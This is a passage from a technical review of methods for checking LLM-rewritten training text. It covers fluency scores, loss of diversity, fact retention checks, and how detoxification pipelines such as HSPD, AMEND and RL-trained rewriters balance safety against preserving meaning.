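Most of the recent evidence on fluency checks comes from style transfer, and detoxification is the kind of style transfer closest to revising text for safety. Mukherjee and colleagues collected people's fluency ratings for rewrites by GPT-3.5, Llama-2, Mistral and older BART models. They then calculated the correlation between each automatic score and the ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no linear relationship. The table gives their results for detoxification and for sentiment transfer, which turns positive statements negative or the reverse.

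| Fluency score | English sentiment | English detoxification | Hindi sentiment | Hindi detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, GPT-2 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.11 | 0.17 |
| Perplexity, GPT-2 fine-tuned on the target style | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Rating by GPT-4 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Rating by Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | −0.01 |

Perplexity did very poorly throughout. For English detoxification, the correlation between GPT-2's ranking of the texts and the human ranking was 0.00. GPT-4 was clearly better at judging sentiment rewrites but hardly better at judging detoxification.

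These results mainly suggest that perplexity and GPT-4 scores are bad at ranking readable texts. They may still be able to detect gibberish. Models like GPT-3.5 rarely write ungrammatical sentences, so most of the rewrites were probably fluent, and correlations tend to be low when nearly all the texts deserve the same rating. Poor ranking of readable texts is less of a problem for a quality floor, which only has to exclude the worst texts.

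GPT-4 also agreed much better with people about the overall quality of detoxified English, with a correlation of 0.65. A developer who validated a judge only on overall quality could therefore overestimate how well it judges fluency. The same caution applies to D2D's helpfulness score, which is an average of ratings by GPT-4o, a model of the same generation. Newer models may well be better judges.

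Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, ran a larger comparison in nine languages. Native speakers had rated whether each text from 20 detoxification systems was grammatical and readable, answering "yes", "partially" or "no". One automatic score counted how many short character sequences a rewrite shared with a version by a human writer. Its correlation with the human ratings was close to zero in five of the nine languages, including English, because a good rewrite can use quite different words.

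xCOMET, a model built to score machine translations, did better. It compares the original, the rewrite and the human version. Its agreement with people was weak in German and Hindi and moderate in Amharic and Russian. Of the general-purpose language models, Llama-3.3-70B agreed best with people in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Ukrainian. For English, the best judge was a much smaller Llama model that Protasov and colleagues had fine-tuned on human ratings of 14 of the systems and tested on the other six. This suggests that a few thousand human ratings may be worth more than a bigger judge, at least in English.

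*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) cites much more favourable results for xCOMET, which correlated almost perfectly with human ratings of fluency in experiments by the organisers of a detoxification competition. The organisers may have compared average scores for whole systems, which would raise the correlation because errors on single texts cancel out. A revision loop chooses between individual texts, so the weaker results of Protasov and colleagues are more relevant. xCOMET also needs a human version of each text, which a developer revising thousands of answers won't have.

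### Rewritten texts become more alike

A dataset can become monotonous even if every text in it is fluent. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested this on 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts, all from before the release of ChatGPT. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite each text, then measured how much the texts varied in writing complexity.

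The variance, a measure of this spread, usually fell. The study's main result is a drop of 21% to 50%. For two of the prompts, one to rephrase the text and one to correct its grammar, the study gives separate results for each model and type of text. Variance fell in 11 of these 12 cases. The largest drop was for stories that Llama 3 had rephrased, from 0.0091 to 0.0045. Variance rose only when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

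A check on meaning would have missed the change, since 87% of the rewrites scored above 0.95 for similarity to their originals. Sourati and colleagues also found that rewriting shifted texts towards a particular voice. Software that guesses an author's traits from their writing more often attributed the rewritten texts to older people, to men and to Democrats.

Repeated rewriting can narrow a text's wording further. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the paraphrases soon began to alternate between two forms, so each one resembled the version from two rounds before. On a scale where 1 means identical, versions two rounds apart had an average similarity of 0.60 for Llama-3-70B and 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with about 0.32 between an ordinary single paraphrase and its source.

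Wang and colleagues also sampled several paraphrases in each round and measured their variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different texts a set contains. It is calculated from the similarities between all pairs:

Vendi = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by the number of texts. Two completely different texts score 2 and two identical ones score 1. If their similarity is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and the score is about 1.22. In the experiment, the Vendi score fell along with perplexity, so the more predictable the paraphrases became, the fewer different ones the model produced.

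The pattern persisted when switching between four models or four prompts. A more elaborate prompt requiring varied grammar weakened it, reducing the similarity for GPT-4o-mini from 0.80 to 0.67. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms between rounds had little effect, while swapping words around had more.

CTRL seems more prone to this than D2D. It rewrites an answer five times and always keeps the most predictable versions, much like the conditions in which Wang and colleagues saw variety collapse. Its request for an "alternative perspective" may help a little, since the cycles appeared in tasks that a model can easily reverse, such as paraphrasing, polishing and translation. D2D adds new phrases in each round and selects for surprise, so its texts are less likely to return to an earlier form. Repetition in D2D's texts is more likely to come from the shared list of phrases.

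Training on less varied text can make the next model's output less varied too. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) summarises several studies in which training on model-written text made output less diverse, and *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes this process as a cycle. The effect should be modest when a developer revises only 5% of a dataset, as in D2D, and larger when most of the training text is rewritten.

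Wang and colleagues also tested whether variety matters for training. They enlarged a set of news articles with five rounds of paraphrasing, then trained a small model to sort articles by topic. Its accuracy was 83.1% without the paraphrases, 83.8% when each round kept the least surprising version, and 84.4% when each round kept the most surprising. The differences are small, and sorting news is very different from answering questions safely, but the results are consistent with those of Niklaus and colleagues, whose models learned more from messy but varied rewrites than from tidy, repetitive ones.

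## Checking that revised text keeps its information

A revised answer can read well and still lose facts. A developer needs to know whether the revised text is informative and whether it keeps the original's information. A judge can rate the first by reading the revised text alone, but the second requires comparing it with the original.

Suppose the question is why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains, and the original answer is:

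> Water boils at 100 °C at sea level but at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres, so the pasta cooks more slowly.

A revision might read:

> Water boils at 100 °C at sea level but at about 80 °C at 3,000 metres, so the pasta cooks more slowly. Always take care with boiling water.

The revision is relevant, clear and cautious, but one number is wrong. Many common checks would miss this.

### The helpfulness rubric

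CTRL and D2D both rely on the helpfulness score to keep revised text informative. A language model rates an answer on four criteria:

- relevance, or how directly the text addresses the query
- clarity, or how easy it is to understand
- comprehensiveness, or how fully it covers the subject
- usefulness of knowledge, or how much it helps a reader understand the topic

The score is the average of the four ratings. When Liu and colleagues shortened CTRL's scale for D2D, they removed the comprehensiveness level for a text that covers the key points but may overlook minor details. Losing minor details is probably the most common kind of loss in rewriting. For such a text, D2D's judge has to choose between a 3, for a text that leaves out important aspects, and a 4, for one with few gaps.

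No criterion covers whether the answer is true. The closest is the bottom level for usefulness, which mentions text that may confuse or mislead the reader. The judge doesn't compare the revision with the original, so it could detect the wrong boiling point only if it had learned the right one in training. A strong model could probably catch that error, but not a mistake in the opening hours of a particular clinic or the dosage rules in a hospital's own records. D2D is meant for models that customers adapt to specialised fields, where such details matter most.

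A revision that omits information can also pass. If the revision dropped both temperatures and said only that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude, the judge might take one point off for comprehensiveness, which D2D's minimum score would allow.

Liu and colleagues checked CTRL on 100 texts, measuring average helpfulness after one, three and five rounds. It held steady or rose, which they credit to the many sampling attempts that they say "enrich the provided knowledge".

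This is weak evidence that the texts kept their information. CTRL had already used the helpfulness score to remove poor candidates, so the remaining texts were bound to score fairly well. An average can also hide serious losses in a few texts. Any added knowledge must have come from the rewriting model itself, since it was given only the query and the existing answer, and the check did not test whether the additions were correct. CTRL's instruction also asks for an alternative perspective, so its revisions may well make different points from the originals even when the method works as intended.

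### Embedding similarity

The most common way to compare two texts is to measure their semantic similarity. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar subjects. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

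A single vector summarises the whole text, so a small change in wording usually moves it only slightly, even if the change reverses the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Negating the sentence gave 0.98, so the opposite claim scored as closer to the original than the harmless edit did.

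*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this problem "negation blindness". It proposes weighting the vector's dimensions differently so that a paraphrase scores higher than a negated version. It applies these weights only to tasks that involve negation, because tasks such as sorting texts by topic depend on other information in the vector and should group a claim with its denial.

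Embedding models can also miss a swapped subject and object, or a description attached to the wrong noun, according to *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026). As the title indicates, training the models to notice such differences makes them generalise less well as search tools.

Embeddings also handle numbers poorly. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested how well embeddings reflect the closeness of different measurements. The rank correlation averaged only 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Fitting a new weight to every dimension raised it to 0.36, so cosine similarity's weighting of the dimensions is not the only problem.

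Some embedding models process only the beginning of a long text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) used cosine similarity as one of four checks on 91,953 rewritten abstracts, with a model that processed at most the first 512 tokens of each. That is enough for most abstracts, but a long web page can lose its entire second half without affecting the score.

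Embedding similarity can still show that a revision has gone off topic, but a high score mainly means that the two texts are about the same topic.

### BERTScore

BERTScore compares texts token by token. A language model gives every token a vector that depends on its context. The method then matches each token of the original, x, with the most similar token of the revision, y, and averages the similarities. It does the same in the other direction:

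recall = (1/|x|) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

precision = (1/|y|) · Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here |x| and |y| are the numbers of tokens in x and y. Recall falls when the revision leaves something out, and precision falls when it adds something. The final score is usually 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

Matching individual tokens gives a more detailed comparison than using one vector per text, but averaging the token scores still hides small errors. Suppose the original has 25 tokens, and 24 of them have matches with a similarity of 0.98. The other is a number that was changed in the revision, and its best match has a similarity of 0.80. Recall is then (24 × 0.98 + 0.80) / 25 ≈ 0.973. With the correct number, it would have been about 0.98. An ordinary change of wording could easily lower the score by more than this difference of about 0.007.

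BERTScore detects a complete breakdown. In the D2D experiments, removing the helpfulness floor cut the BERTScore of Llama-3-8B's answers from 0.88 to 0.26. But Liu and colleagues used it only to compare the trained model's answers with reference answers, not to compare the revised training texts with their originals.

### Counting numbers and names

A quick way to catch changed figures is to extract the numerals from both texts and compare the two sets. The study of rewritten abstracts also does this, after removing the commas from large numbers. In the pasta example, the original contains {100, 90, 3000} and the revision contains {100, 80, 3000}, so the revision keeps two of the three numerals, drops 90 and adds 80.

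The method treats "ninety" as a missing number, and it would give a perfect score to a revision that swapped the two temperatures. It also doesn't check facts without numbers.

Software can count names of people, places and organisations in the same way, but the results can be hard to interpret. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) had a language model rewrite entertainment articles and found that only about 52% of the names remained. Yet in a manual review of 10 rewrites, 9 had kept the key facts well enough for the study's purposes. Rewriting shortened the average article from 231 words to 139, so many of the lost names may have been minor. The reviewers may also have been lenient. Ten texts are too few to show how often rewrites keep the key facts, since 9 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

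### Entailment tests and fact-by-fact checks

An entailment test checks whether one text follows from another. A classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The test finds claims that the revision added when the original is the premise, and claims that it dropped when the revision is the premise.

For the pasta revision, a good classifier should find that the original contradicts the claim about 80 °C and doesn't imply the advice to take care with boiling water. D2D adds advice like this on purpose, so a strict entailment test would reject most of its output. A developer would need to separate new advice, which is acceptable, from new factual claims, which need checking.

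Entailment classifiers work best on single sentences, so it helps to break the text up first. In a claim-by-claim check, a language model splits the original into short factual claims and labels each one as supported, omitted or contradicted by the revision. The pasta answer contains three:

1. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level. (supported)
2. It boils at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres. (contradicted)
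3. Pasta therefore cooks more slowly in the mountains. (supported)

The revision keeps two out of three claims, and this loss is much easier to notice than a 0.007 drop in BERTScore. Splitting the revision into claims and checking each one against the original would find claims that aren't in the original.

A model can also check a revision by writing questions that can be answered from the original, such as "At what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres?", and then answering them from each text separately. A different answer from the revised text suggests that the revision changed a fact, and no answer suggests that it left one out. This method can find only the losses that its questions cover.

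Both methods usually give trivial and vital claims equal weight, and mistakes by the models that run them carry over into the results. They also take more computation than a similarity score. Checking all 325 of CTRL's candidates for one answer this way would take a lot of computation, but a developer could check only the three that remain after the last round.

### Lost and invented facts in pretraining rewrites

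Some recent work on pretraining data measures fact retention directly, though not in text rewritten for safety. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) trained small models to rewrite web text to a higher quality. It sampled 30,000 documents and checked how many of each original's key points the rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted. RePro's rewrites supported 95% of the key points. They omitted up to 92% fewer key points than rewrites from methods that simply prompt a language model, even though one of those methods used a 70-billion-parameter model.

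RePro gets these results by training the rewriter on several rewards at once. One is a quality score from a language-model judge with 13 criteria, including coherence and novelty of knowledge. The others reward the rewriter for reaching a BERTScore of at least 0.65 with the original, keeping its structure, and staying within 1.25 times its length. RePro's rewrites had an average BERTScore of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for plain prompting and 0.56 when Yu and Xiong trained the rewriter without the BERTScore reward.

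They also trained a version on quality alone. Its quality score quickly rose to a high level, while its scores for keeping the original's meaning, structure and length fell sharply. Text can therefore score well on quality while having less and less to do with the source. This is also the main weakness of the helpfulness rubric, although D2D and CTRL only require a minimum score on their rubric, so they should optimize less strongly for it. The loss also seems to make the text less useful for training. On a set of 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, a model with 400 million parameters scored 0.195 after training on data with the quality-only rewrites and 0.217 with the full method.

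The 95% figure covers only the original's key points, so it doesn't count invented facts. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, checked for these in rewritten French medical web pages. They told the rewriting model not to invent medical facts or values, and it skipped pages with too little medical content, partly to reduce the risk of making some up. A language-model judge compared 501 rewrites with their sources. It flagged invented facts in 9.0%, altered negation in 1.6%, and changed clinical relations, such as which drug treats which disease, in 3.6%. It flagged at least one of these problems in 10.4% of the rewrites.

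The judge may have made errors, so these rates are approximate. Even so, 10.4% of the dataset's 13.6 million rewritten documents would be about 1.4 million. D2D may well do worse, because its instructions call for new ideas and it rewrites the same answer up to five times.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also trains a rewriter to stay faithful to the source, using a method called SynPro. It checks the rewriter on 1,000 new documents with both embedding similarity and BERTScore, and adds a faithfulness classifier and a count of names for texts converted to another format. Using several measures is a useful precaution because a rewriter can learn to score well on the one it was trained on without staying faithful, but is less likely to do so on several others as well.

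### How far to trust a language-model judge

Claim-by-claim checks and helpfulness ratings both depend on a language model's judgment, which can be unreliable. When Maini and colleagues needed safety ratings for web pages, they found that small Llama models often rated harmless pages 4 or 5 out of 5 for danger when human reviewers gave them 0. Llama-3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The article included a joke about the sun sending radiation at people. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets for small children a 3, citing "illegal activity".

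These judges were small and rated danger, not information, and GPT-4o rated the same two pages correctly. But the sunglasses case suggests that a judge can respond to individual words and miss a text's meaning. If so, phrases such as "evidence-based" and "reliable sources", which D2D inserts deliberately, might raise the score a judge gives an answer without making the answer more accurate.

Language-model judges also tend to give long answers higher scores, and D2D's revisions often add material, so length would inflate their scores further if GPT-4o already scores its own writing too highly. A bias of 0.3 points would let a revision that deserves a 4.2 pass a floor of 4.5.

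A judge's mistakes matter more when a method chooses among many candidates. In its last round, D2D picks three texts out of 48. Suppose 10 of the 48 contain an invented fact and the judge rejects 8 of those. The remaining two have a good chance of being picked, because D2D selects for surprising text and an invented detail is often more surprising than a true one. CTRL selects for predictable text, which might instead favour vague statements and popular misconceptions.

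A developer can reduce these risks by using a judge from a different model family, showing it the original text, and asking about one claim at a time. Comparing the judge's answers with people's on a small sample also helps. Maini and colleagues used 128 web pages to help choose their judge, which were enough to expose the problem.

### The Duluth postcard

The Duluth example from *Safety Pretraining* shows these losses. The original web page has a short caption for the postcard, followed by clutter such as image counts and an invitation to comment. The table compares the facts in the caption with those in the part of the parent-child conversation that the paper prints.

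| Fact in the caption | Printed part of the dialogue |
|---|---|
| The image is a postcard | Kept |
| It shows a lynching | Kept |
| The lynchings took place in 1920 | Missing; "a long time ago" |
| They took place in Duluth, Minnesota | Missing; "our country" |
| There were three victims | Missing; "some people" |
| The victims were Black | Implied by a mention of racism |
| Two were hanging and one was on the ground | Partly kept; the one on the ground is missing |
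| Such postcards were popular souvenirs in the US | Missing |

Two of the eight facts appear in full, two appear in part and four are missing. The paper shows only the start of the dialogue and notes that it continues, so some of the missing facts may come later.

The dialogue also adds a false detail. The child describes people "hanging from trees", but the caption doesn't mention trees, and the mob in Duluth hanged its victims from a light pole. The rewriting model probably added the trees because that is the most common image of a lynching. A reader who didn't know the history would have no reason to doubt the detail.

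Embedding similarity would probably miss most of this, since both texts are about a picture of a lynching. Comparing numerals would catch the missing year but not the number of victims, which the caption gives in words. It would also count the page's "13 images" and "0 image comments" as lost information, so a developer would have to remove such clutter first. A claim-by-claim check should find both the omissions and the trees.

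The format, rather than safety, probably explains the missing facts, since none of them is dangerous. The instruction for parent-child conversations is to keep the original ideas, but it doesn't mention names, dates or numbers, and parents rarely give small children exact dates. Maini and colleagues choose a format at random for each page, and the other options include podcasts and textbook chapters. A textbook version of the same caption might well have kept the year and the city.

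Maini and colleagues knew that rewriting could lose information. They first asked for a summary that avoided explicit details, but the results often skipped critical ones. They then asked for a disclaimer and educational context, which produced wordy texts that still omitted key points. They got the best results by asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud, with instructions to retain as much knowledge as possible and to keep every sentence safe out of context. They also had GPT-4o write reference rewrites and asked it what the other versions had left out. They report that the final prompts preserved more facts, but they don't give a retention rate, so it is hard to tell whether the Duluth dialogue is typical.

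### An uninformative paraphrase test

A retention rate is useful only if the test used to measure it can detect lost information. Njeh, Nakouri and Jaafar (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models*, built a model that rewrites toxic or unsafe chatbot answers. To check that it preserved meaning, they used MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs from news articles that human annotators had marked as equivalent in meaning or not. They rewrote both sentences of each pair separately, then had a classifier judge whether the pair was equivalent. The classifier's accuracy was 0.568 on the original pairs and 0.561 on the rewritten ones. They concluded that the rewriting did not significantly alter meaning.

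The classifier was already doing badly before any rewriting. About 67% of the pairs in MRPC are equivalent, so a program that always answered "equivalent" would have an accuracy of about 67%. The classifier's accuracy was about ten percentage points lower.

Random guessing could produce both results. A program that ignored the sentences and answered "equivalent" 70% of the time would be right on 0.67 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.30 = 0.568 of the pairs. If it answered "equivalent" 68% of the time, it would be right on 0.561. The classifier may not have been guessing, but a score that guessing can match gives little information about meaning. The rewriting could have destroyed a lot of content without lowering the score much.

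The test never compares a rewritten sentence with its own original, so it could miss lost information even with a perfect classifier. Suppose a pair consists of "The company cut 300 jobs on Monday" and "The firm laid off 300 workers on Monday". If the model rewrote both as "The company made some changes", they would still be equivalent and would pass the test. News sentences are also rarely toxic, so the model may have changed them very little.

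A better test would compare each rewrite with its source and include some deliberate errors. A developer could take 100 originals, change one number or remove one "not" in each, and run the check on the altered copies. If these copies score about as well as accurate paraphrases, a good score on the real revisions is weak evidence that they kept their facts.

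## Scoring safety and meaning together

The safest rewrite of a text is often not the most faithful one. The designers of a pipeline that measures both safety and similarity have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

Most research on the trade-off between safety and meaning concerns detoxification. Toxicity (insults, hate speech and similar language) is only part of safety, since a model can politely answer a harmful query. But toxicity is easier to score automatically than other parts of safety, which makes the trade-off with meaning easier to measure.

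### How HSPD rewrites a text

In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline called HSPD (Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification) to clean a dataset before training, and applied it to a collection of hate speech.

HSPD first prompts Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to turn harmful content into "legal and reasonable content that conforms to human values". The prompt includes one example, in which "a terrible fact" becomes "a bad fact". It also supplies the opening words of the reply, which probably makes refusals less common. Although the pipeline's name suggests that it preserves meaning, the prompt contains no instruction to do so.

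HSPD also changes how the model picks each token. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the hate speech itself. As the larger model writes, both models score every possible next token. A token that the toxic model favours much more than the rewriting model does is probably a toxic one, so HSPD lowers its score. The strength of this suppression depends on δ, a measure of how far the two models' predictions differ:

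α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

The number of tokens to suppress is α times the size of the vocabulary, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of half the vocabulary. HSPD picks the tokens with the largest gap between the toxic model's log probability and the rewriting model's. For each one, the new score is

s′ = s_base − α · |s_toxic|

where s_base and s_toxic are the two models' raw scores, before the software converts them to probabilities.

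Suppose δ is 0.5, so α is about 0.29. The rewriting model gives a neutral word a score of 5.0 and an insult 4.5, which makes the insult 61% as likely as the neutral word. If the toxic model gives the insult a score of 8, the insult's new score is 4.5 − 0.29 × 8 ≈ 2.2, which makes it 6% as likely. When the two models make similar predictions, α is close to zero and HSPD barely changes the scores.

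This is a less strict version of contrastive decoding, an earlier technique that also compares two models but rules out every token below a probability cut-off. Shao and colleagues argue that the cut-off removes too many useful words and can make the rewrite incoherent.

HSPD samples three rewrites of each text at each of six temperatures between 0.6 and 1.5, then keeps the one with the best combined score. This gives 18 candidates per text, compared with 325 for CTRL and 208 for D2D.

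### A weighted sum

The combined score is

Score = λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s

where t is the candidate's toxicity according to a classifier called Detoxify, s is its embedding similarity to the original, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A higher λ favours safety. Shao and colleagues use 0.5 for their main results.

The table scores four invented candidates with two values of λ, and also with the product (1 − t) × s.

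| Candidate | Toxicity | Similarity | Sum, λ = 0.5 | Sum, λ = 0.7 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a cautious rewrite | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.775 | 0.845 | 0.570 |
| B, a close rewrite | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.630 |
| An unchanged copy | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.550 | 0.370 | 0.100 |
| A clumsy rewrite | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.275 |

B scores better at λ = 0.5 and A does at λ = 0.7. They tie at about 0.55, so a small change in λ can change which text goes into the training data. The right value of λ depends on how much worse it is to train on a toxic text than on an uninformative one.

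Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. If the candidates for one text differ by 0.6 in toxicity but only 0.05 in similarity, toxicity will determine the ranking at λ = 0.5. If token suppression has already made every candidate safe, similarity will determine it instead. A developer should therefore check the spread of both scores before choosing a weight.

The similarity score can also be wrong. In one example from Shao and colleagues, a complaint that foreigners make the writer furious becomes a statement that foreigners "just don't bother me". Embeddings handle negation poorly, so a reversal like this may still get a high score.

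### Products and minimum scores

Detoxification researchers usually compare systems with a product. *MultiParaDetox* (2024) gives the standard formula:

J = (1/n) · Σᵢ STA(yᵢ) · SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ) · FL(yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the toxic text and yᵢ is its rewrite. STA measures whether the rewrite is non-toxic, SIM how similar it is to the original, and FL how fluent it is.

A very low score on either measure reduces a product much more than a sum. In the table above, the sum at λ = 0.5 ranks the unchanged copy above the clumsy rewrite, because perfect similarity makes up for high toxicity, while the product ranks the copy far below the rewrite. The product would also give a refusal a low score. A reply such as "I can't help with that" might have a toxicity of 0 and a similarity of 0.2, which gives 0.6 with the sum but 0.2 with the product.

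The product J is only as reliable as the scores it multiplies. Protasov and colleagues compared three versions of J with human judgments in nine languages, and the older version agreed with them least in all nine. That version measured fluency by the output's character overlap with a human rewrite, which *SynthDetoxM* also describes as a coarse approximation. The newer formula in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* bases 40% of the similarity score on comparison with the original text and 60% on comparison with a human rewrite, and it penalises output that is more toxic than the human version.

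A developer without human versions can still measure similarity to the original alone, which may be good enough. Protasov and colleagues found that this measure matched human judgments of meaning better than the combination did in five of the nine languages.

A third option is to set minimum scores first and rank afterwards. Wang (2026) objects in *AMEND* that a weighted sum can let a rewrite avoid toxicity by changing the subject. AMEND discards any candidate that scores below 0.72 on similarity or 0.70 on fluency, then ranks the rest by 0.55 × safety + 0.30 × similarity + 0.15 × fluency. It would reject candidate A whatever the weight on safety. If every candidate fails, AMEND accepts none, and the developer of a training pipeline could then delete the text or have a person rewrite it.

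D2D's helpfulness floor works similarly, but a floor on similarity protects the original's meaning more directly. However, there is little evidence that AMEND's thresholds help. On 100 toxic sentences, choosing among three differently prompted rewrites gave a joint score of 0.589, compared with 0.539 for the best single prompt. This shows that having several candidates helps, but not that the thresholds do, because Wang did not rank the same candidates without them.

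The same experiments give little reason to rewrite a text more than once. Allowing up to three rounds instead of one raised the joint score by only 0.006, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one case, the toxicity score rose from 0.08 after the first round to 0.78 after the second.

### Training the rewriter on both aims

A developer can also train the rewriting model to balance safety and meaning, so that it needs only one attempt per text. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, did this with reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned a model on about 2,000 toxic sentences with human rewrites, after removing pairs whose similarity was below 0.5. The model then wrote four rewrites of each toxic sentence in the training set, and each rewrite o of a sentence s earned a reward:

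R = λ · NonToxic(o) + Sim(s, o)

Training made rewrites with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. A penalty limited how far the model drifted from its starting point.

The best results came with λ = 5. Dividing the reward by λ + 1 gives HSPD's formula with a weight of 5/6, or about 0.83, on safety. Setting λ to 5 strongly favours candidate A, with a reward of 5.35, over B, with 4.40. It would even favour the refusal, with 5.20, over B. The initial fine-tuning helps to prevent refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 278 of 671 test sentences when Yu and colleagues only prompted it, and still refused 99 after reinforcement learning alone.

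Raising λ from 1 to 5 increased the share of non-toxic rewrites from 92.9% to 96.0% and lowered average similarity from 0.845 to 0.824. At λ = 7, the non-toxic share fell to 95.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the classifier in the reward missed some toxicity that the test classifier detected, so giving it more weight stopped helping. The reward did not include fluency, and 88.4% of the final model's rewrites were grammatical, compared with 93.1% for a Llama model fine-tuned on the whole set of human rewrites.

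The final model's J was 0.696, compared with 0.654 for the human rewrites. Yu and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms human annotators. More likely, the model scored higher because J favors rewrites that stay close to the original wording. The human rewrites were about as safe and fluent as the model's, but their similarity was only 0.773, perhaps because people were more willing to restructure a sentence.

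### What each part of HSPD contributes

The work on J, AMEND and reinforcement learning evaluates the rewrites themselves. Shao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on HSPD's output and measured the models' toxicity. Each model received prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about social groups, and wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which Detoxify scored at least one continuation above 0.5.

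The tests of HSPD's parts used GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, at a single temperature of 0.7. The versions that included ranking chose among three candidates.

| Training text | Similarity to original | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untreated model) | — | 0.54 | 17.53 |
| Prompt only | 0.845 | 0.48 | 15.82 |
| Prompt and ranking | 0.866 | 0.48 | 15.34 |
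| Prompt and token suppression | 0.847 | 0.26 | 15.89 |
| All three parts | 0.869 | 0.28 | 16.45 |
| Full system, six temperatures | — | 0.18 | 21.45 |

Token suppression accounts for most of the safety gain without reducing similarity. Adding ranking slightly raises both similarity, from 0.847 to 0.869, and toxicity probability, from 0.26 to 0.28. This may be because suppression had already made most candidates fairly safe, so similarity decided the ranking.

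Unlike the "all three parts" version, the full system uses 18 candidates and temperatures up to 1.5. Toxicity probability falls by another 0.10, and perplexity rises by 5 points. None of the smaller versions raised perplexity above that of the untreated model, so for GPT2-XL the damage to fluency seems to come from the wider sampling rather than from suppression. High temperatures produce more unusual wording, and a ranking based on toxicity and similarity does not penalize it. A fluency score or threshold, as in J or AMEND, might have rejected such wording.

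### The cost in the trained models

The next table compares models before and after fine-tuning on HSPD's revised text. The toxicity figures cover the kinds of hate speech that HSPD revised. Distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences that are unique, measures the variety of a model's continuations. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | MMLU accuracy |
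|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 17.53 → 21.45 | 0.43 → 0.22 | 31.81% → 30.83% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 7.46 → 18.42 | 0.41 → 0.21 | 40.89% → 38.60% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 16.67 → 22.87 | 0.42 → 0.25 | 34.10% → 32.79% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 10.72 → 24.96 | 0.43 → 0.21 | 39.26% → 35.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 → 0.20 | — | 0.40 → 0.25 | 49.38% → 46.44% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.55 → 0.20 | — | 0.41 → 0.24 | 47.22% → 44.21% |

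Toxicity fell sharply in every model. The abstract gives the fall for GPT2-XL as 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is a competing method's result. A prompt counts as toxic if any of its 25 continuations is toxic, so these figures are much higher than the rate for a single continuation. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, LLaMA2-7B's fall from 0.59 to 0.16 would mean a fall from about 3.5% to 0.7% per continuation.

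Detoxify both ranks the candidates and scores the trained models, so the results may partly reflect what it fails to detect. A count of toxic word stems in GPT2-XL's output shows a smaller improvement, from 37.9 to 22.6 per thousand tokens. The count ignores context, but it suggests the model still used much of the same vocabulary.

Shao and colleagues seem too generous in calling the effect on ordinary tasks negligible. Random guessing would get 25% on MMLU, so LLaMA2-7B lost about 14% of its margin over guessing and Falcon-7B lost about 29%.

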